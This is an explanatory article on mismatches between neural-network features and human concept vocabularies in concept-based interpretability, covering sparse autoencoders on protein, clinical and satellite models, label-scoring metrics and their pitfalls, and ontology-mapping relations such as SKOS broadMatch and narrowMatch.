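# When a model's features do not fit human concepts: mismatch in concept-based explanation

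## What concept-based explanation assumes and how a vocabulary can fail to fit

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network computes in terms people already use, such as "striped", "kinase domain" or "negative sentiment". Researchers apply them to image classifiers, language models, protein models and models of patient records. Every such explanation draws on a concept vocabulary, the list of human terms it may contain. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's internal parts match those terms.

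ESM-2, for example, is a protein language model that learned by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a very large collection of sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) split the internal activity of its smallest version into numbered features. One of them, f/8386, becomes active on the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from repeats of six amino acids. Simon and Zou wanted to name features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label known proteins and their parts, but it has no annotation for this motif. The motif also occurs in proteins with quite different functions, so a name based on function would not fit either. Simon and Zou then had the language model Claude describe the feature, but the description predicted its activity less well than Claude's descriptions did for two features that were each tied to a single structure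 and function.

### What the methods read

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, which together are its representation of the input. The small ESM-2 has 320 activations for every amino acid at every layer. A feature is a unit inside a model whose activation varies with the input. It may be a single neuron (one of the 320 numbers), a direction (a weighted mix of them), or a unit that another tool constructs.

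A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on representations to predict a label, for example whether an amino acid sits in a binding site. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a similar procedure for finding a concept vector. The researcher feeds the network images with and without stripes, fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations, and takes the direction at right angles to the boundary as the concept vector. The researcher then shifts activations slightly toward the striped side along this vector and measures how often the score for "zebra" rises.

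A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is the strength of one feature on the input x. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Simon and Zou's dictionaries had 10,240 features per layer, where the model had 320 neurons. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

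A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the vocabulary built in. It first predicts scores for named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then computes its answer from those scores.

When used to explain a model, all these methods assume that the available terms can express what the model uses. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) traces this assumption through both CBMs and after-the-fact explainers, and finds no agreed account of what makes a vocabulary interpretable. Two cases give reason to doubt the assumption. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites a small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using a Fourier transform, a method researchers recognised only in retrospect. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence gives stronger reason for doubt, because people cannot do it at all, so there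 is no human procedure whose terms the model might share. Some writers conclude that AI cannot be understood in existing words, but these two cases fall well short of establishing that.

### Starting from the terms or from the model

Supervised methods, such as probes, concept vectors and most CBMs, start from human terms and look for them in the model. A probe can find only what somebody has already defined well enough to label. Its success is also only correlational evidence, because the model may never use the information the probe finds in the activations.

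A method that must always return a label can produce forced matches, labels chosen because they were the best on the list, however poor the fit. CLIP-Dissect, one of the methods in Lee and colleagues' survey, gathers the images that most strongly activate a unit and picks the closest of 20,000 common English words, even if none is close. The best available label can fit very poorly. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports results for 512 units of a scene-recognition network, where each label could combine up to three concepts from a human-annotated image set, such as "white cat, or dog". For the strongest band of activations, the best label's regions contained on average 18% of the unit's activity. The overlap score, which is the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.07. Replacing the human annotations with machine-drawn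 ones raised these figures to only 21% and 0.08. Some of the shortfall may come from the coarse grid on which such units respond, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell that the fit is this loose.

Unsupervised methods, mainly SAEs, find features first and name them afterwards, so any forcing of features into human concepts happens at the naming step. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), all 16,384 features of an SAE for the protein model ESM-C carry biological descriptions written by GPT-5 agents. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, trained an SAE of the same size on ESM-C but used a much stricter rule. They labelled a feature only if it predicted a database concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary did, and 21.3% of features passed. The difference does not measure how many of the GPT-5 descriptions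 are false, because the two SAEs are different and free prose can describe things a database has no entry for. Still, the share of features that get a name clearly depends in large part on the naming rule.

ESM-2 is another example. Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of Simon and Zou's features. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, labeled 87% to 95% of features in the three layers they tabulate from the same small model. They added descriptions based on local shape and sequence, and they counted a feature as labeled if its association with a description was stronger than shuffled labels would produce. They note that passing this test does not measure how well the description predicts the feature.

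Even when a name fits a feature well, the feature itself may be an artefact, something the tool produced and the researcher mistakes for part of the model. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Small changes in training produce very different dictionaries, and even random ones can earn similar scores on automatic tests of interpretability. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) lists related faults, including that a dictionary can absorb a specific concept into a broader feature. It returns to supervision and takes its labels from an expert-maintained clinical ontology, a vocabulary with stated relations between its terms.

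Some methods fall between the two families. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose 25 terms for each image class ("pointy ears" for a cat) and map where each term applies in the pictures. They then solve for the directions that best rebuild the classifier's activations from those maps, so each direction is named before it is found. On a test that removes the top concepts and measures how much the prediction degrades, this method scored 0.902 on the ImageNet photographs, against 0.939 for FACE, whose factors have no names. On the reverse test, which adds concepts back, the named version scored higher, at 0.973 to FACE's 0.952. Akash and colleagues attribute the deletion gap to FACE being free to use any direction that matters for the classifier's predictions. If they are right, requiring names did little harm here, in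 a domain where everyday words are plentiful.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Let F be the set of cases where a feature is active and C the set where a concept applies. Precision is the share of F that lies in C, and recall is the share of C that lies in F. Both are close to 1 in an exact match.

| Mismatch | How feature and concept relate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No term exists | No C in the vocabulary comes close to F | Poor fit for every term | Poor fit for every term |
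| Narrower feature | F covers only part of C | High | Low |
| Broader feature | F covers C and more | Low | High |
| Partial overlap | F and C share cases; neither contains the other | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Relations differ | Each F fits its C, but the links between features do not follow the links between concepts | High | High |

**No term exists.** Swiss-Prot has no term for feature f/8386, although structural biologists do have a phrase for the motif. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe a more extreme case, in which features help predict a protein's properties but have no known functional association in biology. They treat these features as hypotheses about undiscovered mechanisms. A longer list of concepts does not obviously help. Simon and Zou tried 433 concepts and Lu and colleagues more than 9,000, and in both cases about four-fifths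 or more of the features went unlabeled, though the models and the rules differed. This category also has no sharp boundary, because a broad enough term, such as "protein", covers everything. Someone has to decide how much broader than a feature a term can be and still count as its name. Whether any one way of dividing things into concepts is correct is an old philosophical question about natural kinds.

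**The feature is narrower.** Tyrosine recombinases are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Simon and Zou's feature f/7653 is active on only two conserved positions in the relevant domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. On the 45 test proteins, its precision was 1.0 and its recall was 0.011. To avoid penalizing such features, they counted recall by domain, so that one hit anywhere in a domain is enough, and recall rose to 1.0. This adjustment is reasonable for finding recombinases, but it makes a very partial match look exact to someone who wants to know what the feature responds to. Setlur and colleagues found that features sharing one database label can often be told apart by the local shape of the protein chain.

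Features can also be narrow because of the tool used to extract them. According to *Glyph* (2026), a system for clinical data, standard SAEs tend to yield only fine-grained features and to neglect concepts higher in the clinical hierarchy. Glyph instead trains nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones have to encode the coarser concepts.

**The feature can be broader than its label.** Three ESM-2 features are labeled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", after a family of barrel-shaped proteins in bacterial outer membranes. One of them, f/1503, matches the label closely, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels in general. Low precision can also come from missing annotations rather than a broad feature. Another feature, f/939, marks a position in the Nudix box, a short conserved motif,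 and was strongly active on one protein that Swiss-Prot does not label as having the motif. A second database, InterPro, does record a Nudix motif there, so the feature was correct and the Swiss-Prot annotation was incomplete.

**Feature and concept partly overlap.** Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, and its developers associated one SAE feature, f/19746, with prophages, which are viral sequences lodged in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested the feature on a set of genomes. In some genomes it activated cleanly on the prophages, but in others its signal was noisy or it activated in scattered places outside any prophage. As a detector it still averaged 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on the same model. The prophage label is therefore useful, but it does not match exactly where the feature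 activates.

Hospital data can produce the same pattern on a large scale. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that features in the sixth layer of a patient-record model responded on average to about 30 types of record entry. Only 4.4% responded to a single category, such as laboratory tests or medications. Yet in one of the datasets, 92.2% drew more than half their activity from one category, so labelling by majority would have made nearly all of them appear to fit a single category.

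**Features can match individual concepts without capturing the relations between them.** Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Depending on the layer and model, 29% to 59% of their features matched entries in standard gene databases. These matches were fairly loose, since a feature qualified if its top 20 genes were over-represented under some database term. Kendiukhov also used experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time to test 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Only three showed feature responses specific to the genes they are known to regulate, and adding data from several tissues brought the number to five. The models had apparently learned which genes are active together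 but very little about which gene controls which. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a concept missing from the vocabulary can also make the relations among the known ones impossible to reconcile.

### Why the user cannot see the misfit

Users cannot tell from a label alone whether it is correct. All three beta-barrel features have the same label, and a biologist who suppressed one of the broad ones, expecting to affect only TonB-dependent receptors, would also disturb other barrels. Users may also misunderstand the label itself. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that a concept with a familiar name can have a meaning incompatible with the one the user attaches to it, and that "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but gibberish to a patient.

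A missing term is harder still to notice, because nothing in the explanation shows that it is missing. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an extreme case, a model whose inputs are m independent coin flips and whose output is 1 when an odd number of them come up heads. A vocabulary that names every flip predicts the output perfectly, but if one name is removed, the remaining m − 1 concepts predict it no better than guessing, even though each is real, correctly labelled and used by the model.

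## Choosing a concept list and scoring features against it

A researcher has to choose a labelled dataset, a list of concepts, a score and a cut-off before saying that a feature has no human name. Each choice changes which features count as matched.

### From a labelled dataset to a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out a procedure that much later work follows. They needed pictures already marked with where each concept appears, so they merged five image collections into one dataset, Broden. It labels 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. They combined synonyms, left out 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only concepts with at least 10 sample images.

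They then ran an image classifier over the pictures and counted a unit as active wherever its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values across the whole dataset. For each picture, this gave them a map of where each unit was active to compare with a map of where each concept appeared. They scored the overlap between every unit and every concept, counted a score above 0.04 as a match, and labelled the unit with its highest-scoring concept.

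The cut-off of 0.04 is very low. Bau and colleagues report that moving it changes how many units count as concept detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. A stable ranking was enough for them because they wanted to compare networks, but it doesn't establish whether a particular unit should be labelled with a concept.

They also point out that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. Their check with human raters shows this. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, but only 37% in the first, where units respond to simple colours and textures. Raters accepted 82% of the descriptions that other people had written for the same first-layer units. So people could describe most of these units, but Broden lacked the right terms.

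### Scoring one feature against one concept

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cases. A feature fires on 200 of them, a concept holds in 1,000, and both are true of 180. The common measures give very different numbers for this pair.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the feature's cases in which the concept holds | 180/200 = 0.90 |
| Recall | Share of the concept's cases on which the feature fires | 180/1,000 = 0.18 |
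| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.30 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Cases with both, divided by cases with either | 180/1,020 = 0.18 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random case with the concept has a higher activation than a random case without it, counting ties as half | 0.59 |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation between feature and concept | 0.38 |

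The last two values treat the feature as simply on or off. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

A feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.10 here, because the concept holds in a tenth of the cases. This feature's precision is 0.90, so it picks out an almost pure subtype of the concept, but it still counts as unmatched under an F1 cut-off of 0.5. Even if all 200 of its cases had the concept, its F1 would be only 0.33, because a feature with perfect precision needs a recall of at least one third to reach 0.5.

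A quite different feature can also have an F1 of 0.30. Suppose it fires on 1,000 cases and shares 300 of them with the concept. Its precision and recall are both 0.30, so most of the cases it fires on fall outside the concept. The two features have the same F1, but precision and recall together distinguish them, and people who map biomedical ontologies record the two situations as different types of match.

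Cut-offs on different measures are also hard to compare. IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so the cut-off of 0.04 in *Network Dissection* corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. The feature in the example easily exceeds that but falls short of the F1 cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used for proteins.

### Which measures detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for scoring a label. They started with labels known to be good and damaged them in two ways. In one test they deleted half of the concept's positive cases at random, making it too narrow. In the other they added random cases until the concept was twice as large, making it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated units. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every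 test.

Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the activation cut-off changes. Precision, as the table defines it, never fell when the concept became too broad. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the feature.) A popular way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so the label "animal" will get a perfect score for a unit that responds to cats and dogs.

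AUROC fails one of the two tests whichever way round a researcher computes it, because most features and concepts are rare. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 200 cases of a concept in a dataset of 10,000, and half of the concept's labels are then removed. The feature still fires on all 100 cases that remain labeled and on only 100 of the 9,900 others, so AUROC barely changes, from 1 to 0.995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

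Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked whether each metric scored the right label above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU both reached 0.81, and precision alone reached 0.67. F1 and IoU tie because they always rank labels identically. Correlation probably does better because it uses the graded activations, while F1 and IoU treat each unit as either on or off.

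These tests are meant to find the label that best describes a feature, so a label that is too broad should score lower. The F1 in the worked example is low, as it should be, because the concept covers far more than the feature does. But a low score does not mean that the feature and the concept are unrelated.

### How the dataset and the list change the labels

A good measure cannot make up for unsuitable data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used the *Network Dissection* method to label 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, each time with a different part of the Broden dataset. Sixty neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one part and "horse" with the other. Neurons usually scored below 0.04 for the label from the other part, which suggests that most of them were not responding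 to both things.

Concept vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts, the vectors from both datasets detected the concept well, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the datasets contain different mixes of pictures. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They advise choosing pictures that resemble the model's training data.

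They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the model recognizes the room by detecting these objects. But when they trained classifiers for the Broden concepts, the median score (average precision, adjusted for how common a label is) was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for scene classes. All five main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the concept classifiers were linear, while the scene scores came from the fully trained network. Still, if a model can barely detect a concept, that concept is a doubtful label for one of its features.

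Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in an image and then to guess the model's prediction from an explanation. With 8 concepts to check, people recognised 72% of those present. With 32, they recognised 57% and took more than twice as long. Their guesses were right about 64% of the time in both cases, hardly better than the 60% that people achieved from example images alone. Most participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32. The list that a researcher scores features against can be much longer, because this limit applies only to what one explanation shows.

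Marking every concept by hand takes a lot of work when the list is long. La Rosa and Gilpin instead used an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which marks the regions of an image that match any phrase the user types in. They compared the resulting labels with labels from human annotations of the same images. The two sets overlapped by more than 80% for fairly weak activations, but by only 56% for the strongest activations, which researchers usually care about most.

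Some of these differences are minor, such as "CD player" versus "video player" for what is probably the same object. Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, the unit seemed to respond to a visual pattern that the list had no term for, so the two methods gave different wrong labels.

An open vocabulary helps more when nobody has annotated suitable pictures. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a classifier of bird species and first used annotated pictures of everyday scenes. Some of its neurons got labels such as "pool table" with an IoU as high as 0.33, eight times the *Network Dissection* cut-off, so a high score does not show that the dataset was appropriate. They then ran the open-vocabulary method on bird pictures with a list of species, colours and body parts. In a study, 100 participants rated relevance on a scale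 from 1 to 5, giving an average of 1.51 for the everyday-scene annotations and 4.30 for the open vocabulary. A segmentation model with a fixed everyday vocabulary got 2.59, because it produced labels like "bird", which are correct but do not distinguish species.

The user can also repair the list. One neuron in the scene classifier had a label that combined terms like "trade name" and "brand name", with an IoU of 0.09, but the neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not on the list. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms and reran the search, the new label scored higher. The user changes only the list, and the search drops any new term that fits worse than the old ones. But the search always keeps the best score, so repeated additions will tend to raise it, partly by luck. The final label therefore needs a test on pictures that were not used to choose the terms, a separation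 that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend for label scoring in general.

### Proteins: parts of a domain and kinds of domain

Swiss-Prot's concepts range from single amino acids to whole domains. Simon and Zou took 50,000 proteins, split them into a validation half and a test half, and kept the 433 concepts common enough to score. They tried five activation cut-offs for each feature-concept pair and used the one with the highest F1. They computed precision per amino acid but recall per domain, as with the recombinase feature.

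In the worked example, suppose the concept's 1,000 cases are positions in 100 domains, ten in each, and the feature fires at least once in every domain. Recall then rises from 0.18 to 1, and F1 from 0.30 to 0.95. If the feature instead covers every position in 18 of the domains and none in the other 82, its domain-level recall is still 0.18 and it still counts as unmatched. The adjustment therefore helps match features that respond to one part of every domain, but not features that respond to one kind of domain.

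With this scoring, the matched features in a layer covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts, while the matched neurons covered at most 15. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, trained new SAEs on the scrambled model and scored the features again. None of the new features matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The type of each amino acid is in the input, and evidently an SAE can recover it even after random processing. A match with "glycine" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything, while a match with a binding site or a domain is much stronger.

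Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to the 8-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. They used 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and gave every SAE 20,480 features. Two types of SAE each matched 233 concepts in the large model, but only 72 and 95 in the small one. The gap was widest for domains, where the large model's features matched about 76% of the concepts and the small model's matched 20% to 28%. Even the large model's features matched at most 16% of the concepts for short motifs.

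Since the concepts, the scoring and the number of features were the same, the difference must come from the models or from how well an SAE of this size suits each one. So a concept may have no matching feature because the model does not represent it clearly, even if the concept list is fine.

In the same results, coverage looks very different depending on whether a researcher counts matched concepts or matched features. The best SAE matched 49% of the concepts, with 2,677 pairs of feature and concept. Even if every pair involved a different feature, only 13% of the features in the dictionary would have a match.

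### Satellite data: a cut-off that sparse features rarely reach

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found that the number of unmatched features depended largely on the cut-off. They worked with AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite imagery as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active on any square, and compared the features with published maps of land cover and other properties. They sorted the classes on these maps into 20 groups, such as "water" and "cropland". A feature counted as aligned with a group if its AUROC for one of the group's classes was at least 0.65. Features whose inactivity indicated a class also counted.

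The original 64 numbers were very mixed, with a median of 12 groups each. Of the 672 SAE features that separated at least one class better than chance, 8% aligned with exactly one group and 80% with none. These results could mean that the SAE had learned specific concepts, most of which were missing from the maps.

Benson and colleagues tested the first of these conclusions with a second SAE, whose dictionary was a set of random directions kept fixed during training. In this SAE, 89% of features aligned with at most one group, against 88% in the trained SAE, and more features were aligned (234 against 136). The apparent specificity therefore came from sparsity, although learning the dictionary did help to rebuild the original numbers, leaving 2.7% of their variation unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary.

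The arithmetic also undermines the second conclusion. For a feature that is either on or off, AUROC equals (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of the class on which the feature fires and b is the share of everything else on which it fires. To reach 0.65, a must exceed b by at least 0.3. The average feature is active on only 1.6% of squares, so it can hardly ever cover 30% of a broad class such as cropland, however pure it is. The feature in the worked example fails for the same reason, with a = 0.18 and b = 0.002. The 80% therefore includes both pure subtypes of familiar classes and features that may have no counterpart on the maps, and AUROC alone is not enough to determine how many there are of each.

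### When a larger dictionary has more chances to match

Researchers often report the best score that any feature achieves for a concept, which tends to be higher when there are more features to choose from. Suppose an unrelated feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the cut-off for a given concept. If features are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 3% for the 320 neurons in a layer of the small ESM-2 and 64% for an SAE with 10,240 features.

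The simplest control is to confirm each match on new data. Simon and Zou counted a pair only if its F1 was above 0.5 on the validation proteins and again on the test proteins. This works less well if the test set contains near-copies of proteins that the researcher has already used. Setlur and colleagues clustered sequences by similarity and took at most one protein from each cluster, so that large families of similar proteins would not dominate their sample.

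Another control keeps the number of candidate features fixed but removes what the model has learned. Simon and Zou did this with a scrambled model, whose SAEs had as many features as the real model's but matched no biological concepts. A large dictionary alone therefore cannot explain their results. Bau and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

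A study that compares models with dictionaries of different sizes can also give each model the same number of candidates. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared 11 image models by how well their SAE features follow 52 cell types across tissue samples. The dictionaries ranged from 6,144 to 20,480 features, so they clustered each model's features into 3,000 groups and scored the groups. Without grouping, no model's score changed by more than 0.008 and the ranking stayed the same.

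Finally, a researcher can estimate how often chance alone would produce a match. Setlur and colleagues did this by shuffling the labels 100 times for each feature and comparing the results with those from the real labels. Because they tested 10,240 features at once, they then applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false matches among those that pass.

However, a sparse feature can beat chance with only a very weak match to a concept. In Setlur and colleagues' data, a typical chance score was about 0.01 on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect. Depending on the layer, 82% to 95% of the features that passed the test for local protein shape still scored below 0.3. A report of matched features should therefore give the strength of the matches as well as their number.

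### When concepts occur together

A feature can also score well for a concept it does not respond to, if that concept usually appears alongside one it does. In the worked example, suppose a second concept also holds in 1,000 cases and shares 800 of them with the first. If the feature responds only to the first concept, about 144 of its 200 cases will also contain the second. Its precision for the second concept is 0.72, about seven times what chance would give.

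The most direct control is to check the cases where only one of the two concepts is present. The feature should fire on about 36 of the 200 cases with only the first concept and on almost none of the 200 with only the second.

Vilars and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their score, using gene activity measured in the same tissue to locate each cell type. Suppose a group of features has a correlation of 0.7 with T cells, and T cells have a correlation of 0.8 with B cells. If the group follows only T cells, its correlation with B cells should be about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Anything above that suggests the group also responds to B cells. Vilars and colleagues take the root mean square of these excesses over all the other cell types, multiply it by three and subtract the result from the original correlation. If B cells were the only other type and the observed correlation with them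 were 0.66, the excess would be 0.10 and the score for T cells would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

This penalty raised the number of different best-matching groups for the 52 cell types from 34–43, depending on the model, to 46–51. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Co-occurrence therefore affected the names given to features much more than it affected the overall comparison, so it matters most to anyone who plans to use the individual labels.

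Both corrections need data in which the concepts sometimes appear separately. In the tissue samples, a set of marker genes for mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, correlated so closely with ovarian cancer that Vilars and colleagues dropped it and kept the cancer markers. If two concepts always appear together in a dataset, no score can show which one a feature responds to, and the researcher has to find other data.

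## Recording partial matches: what biomedical ontology mapping offers

Medical databases use different names and codes for the same diseases and symptoms. Combining them requires a mapping, which links terms in one terminology to terms in another. People who build mappings run into the same mismatches as people who label a model's features. A term may have no counterpart, or only one that is broader, narrower or partly overlapping. Researchers who label features can borrow the methods that mapping builders have developed for recording these mismatches.

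### Why yes or no is not enough

The simplest mapping is a two-column table in which each row pairs two terms that somebody considered a match. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* that readers of such a table can't tell whether two paired terms mean the same thing or are only related. They also can't tell whether somebody rejected a missing pair or nobody looked at it.

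The problem gets worse when users follow one mapping to the next. Matentzoglu and colleagues did this with a lookup service run by the European Bioinformatics Institute, starting from "free limb" in one anatomy vocabulary. The first mapping led to "limb" in another vocabulary, and the second led to "extremities", which usually means hands and feet. The second mapping was loose, but nothing in the data marked it as loose.

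Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with diseases in their work on *Mondo*, a disease ontology that reconciles 21 sources. When they followed every mapping outward from Refsum disease, a rare metabolic disorder, the chain merged several distinct conditions, including infantile Refsum disease and Zellweger syndrome. Matching by name can also merge distinct diseases. One source lists "Hoffman syndrome" as an exact synonym for a muscle and thyroid disorder, while another lists it as an exact synonym for an immune deficiency with limb malformations.

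### Five relations and what follows from them

SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System) is a web standard that replaces the yes-or-no match with five relations. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines them as follows.

| Relation from A to B | Meaning | From B to A | Can users chain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | A and B are interchangeable, with high confidence, across a wide range of searches | exactMatch | Yes |
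| closeMatch | A and B are interchangeable in some searches | closeMatch | No |
| broadMatch | B is broader than A | narrowMatch | No |
| narrowMatch | B is narrower than A | broadMatch | No |
| relatedMatch | A and B are associated in some other way | relatedMatch | No |

If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, a user may record that A exactly matches C. W3C did not extend this rule to closeMatch, because small differences would add up along the chain. A pair linked by exactMatch cannot also be linked by a broad, narrow or related match, so software can flag a table that gives the same pair conflicting matches.

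SSSOM is a table format that recommends these relations, along with several from formal logic. In the 2022 version, every row must state the two terms (subject and object), the relation between them and how the match was made, for example by comparing names or by expert judgement. Optional columns record the match's author and reviewer, the confidence in it, and the version of each vocabulary.

The direction of these relations is easy to get wrong. In SKOS, "broad" and "narrow" describe the object, so "Red Delicious broadMatch apple" means that apple is the broader term. If the feature is the subject, a feature narrower than its term gets a broadMatch, and a feature broader than its term gets a narrowMatch. *Expanding and refining the Mammalian Phenotype Ontology to enhance disease model discovery* (Bello, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2025) avoids confusion by stating which of its two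 ontologies is the subject and what broadMatch therefore means. The clinical terminology SNOMED CT names both ends in its code "Narrow map source to broad map target", which is clumsy but hard to misread.

Reading the direction of a match backwards leads to wrong conclusions. In the earlier worked example, a feature fired on 200 of 10,000 cases, and 180 of those were among the 1,000 cases of a concept, so the match is a broadMatch. When the feature fires, the concept is present 90% of the time. When it does not fire, the concept is still present in 820 of 9,800 cases, or 8.4%, only slightly below the 10% in the whole dataset. A user who thinks the feature is broader than the concept will wrongly assume that the concept is likely to be absent because the feature did not fire.

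Measured matches are risky to chain. A feature that is narrower than one concept may not be narrower than a second concept that contains most of the first. In the same example, suppose 900 of the concept's 1,000 cases also belong to a second concept. The 100 exceptions could all be among the 180 cases that the feature shares with the first concept. In the worst case, only 80 of the feature's 200 cases belong to the second concept, a precision of 0.40. If the second concept includes the first by definition, as "animal" includes "dog", precision can't fall below 0.90. It is therefore safe to move from a matched term to its parents in an ontology.

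### How often exact matches fail

Lau, Bird and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, mapped 827 terms from MedDRA, a dictionary for drug regulation, to SNOMED CT concepts. Canadian hospitals had used these terms to report harm from medicines. Software first looked up each term in a published map between the two terminologies and found a match for 63.1%. Two pharmacists then checked these matches and searched for the rest independently. They marked each result as equivalent, broader, narrower, inexact or "no map".

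One pharmacist found equivalents for 91.1% of the terms and the other for 85.0%. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They also had 139 discrepancies to resolve, which can't all have been different choices of concept. If they had been, raw agreement would be only 83%, and kappa is never higher than raw agreement. Some were presumably differences over the relation.

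After discussion, 4.7% of the terms remained unmapped. Two clinical experts then reviewed the map and reduced this to 1.6%. Of the 813 mapped terms, 778 had an equivalent concept, 20 a broader one, 8 a narrower one and 7 an inexact one.

This was a favourable case because both terminologies cover symptoms and diagnoses and a partial map between them already existed, whereas a model's features have no published map to start from. The pharmacists and the reviewers accepted every match the software made, but it still missed more than a third of the terms.

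The reviewers sometimes left a term unmapped rather than match it to a broader one. "Euglycemic diabetic ketoacidosis" is a dangerous complication of diabetes in which blood sugar can be close to normal. The nearest concept, "ketoacidosis due to diabetes mellitus", does not convey the near-normal blood sugar. Lau and colleagues listed the term among 13 that are waiting for new SNOMED CT codes.

Exact matches were much rarer in *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026), a study of four published schemes for grading diabetic eye disease. Rovai and Rovai linked 79 findings and grades from these schemes to five standard vocabularies. Of the 153 mappings, 18 were exact, 72 close, 61 broad and two narrow. Some findings, such as venous beading (veins of uneven width), had no term of their own in one vocabulary, so the researchers mapped them to a parent term.

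Another twelve rows record that no suitable term exists. They include a threshold (more than 20 small bleeds and bulges in a quarter of the retina), classes defined by the absence of disease, and the grader's uncertainty. These items matter because the schemes define their grades by such thresholds and absences.

The share of exact matches was 12% for the eye-disease items and 96% for the drug terms. These figures are not directly comparable because Lau and colleagues had no "close" category, and some of their equivalents might count as close under SKOS. A model's features probably resemble the eye-disease items more than the drug terms, since nobody designed the features to fit a vocabulary.

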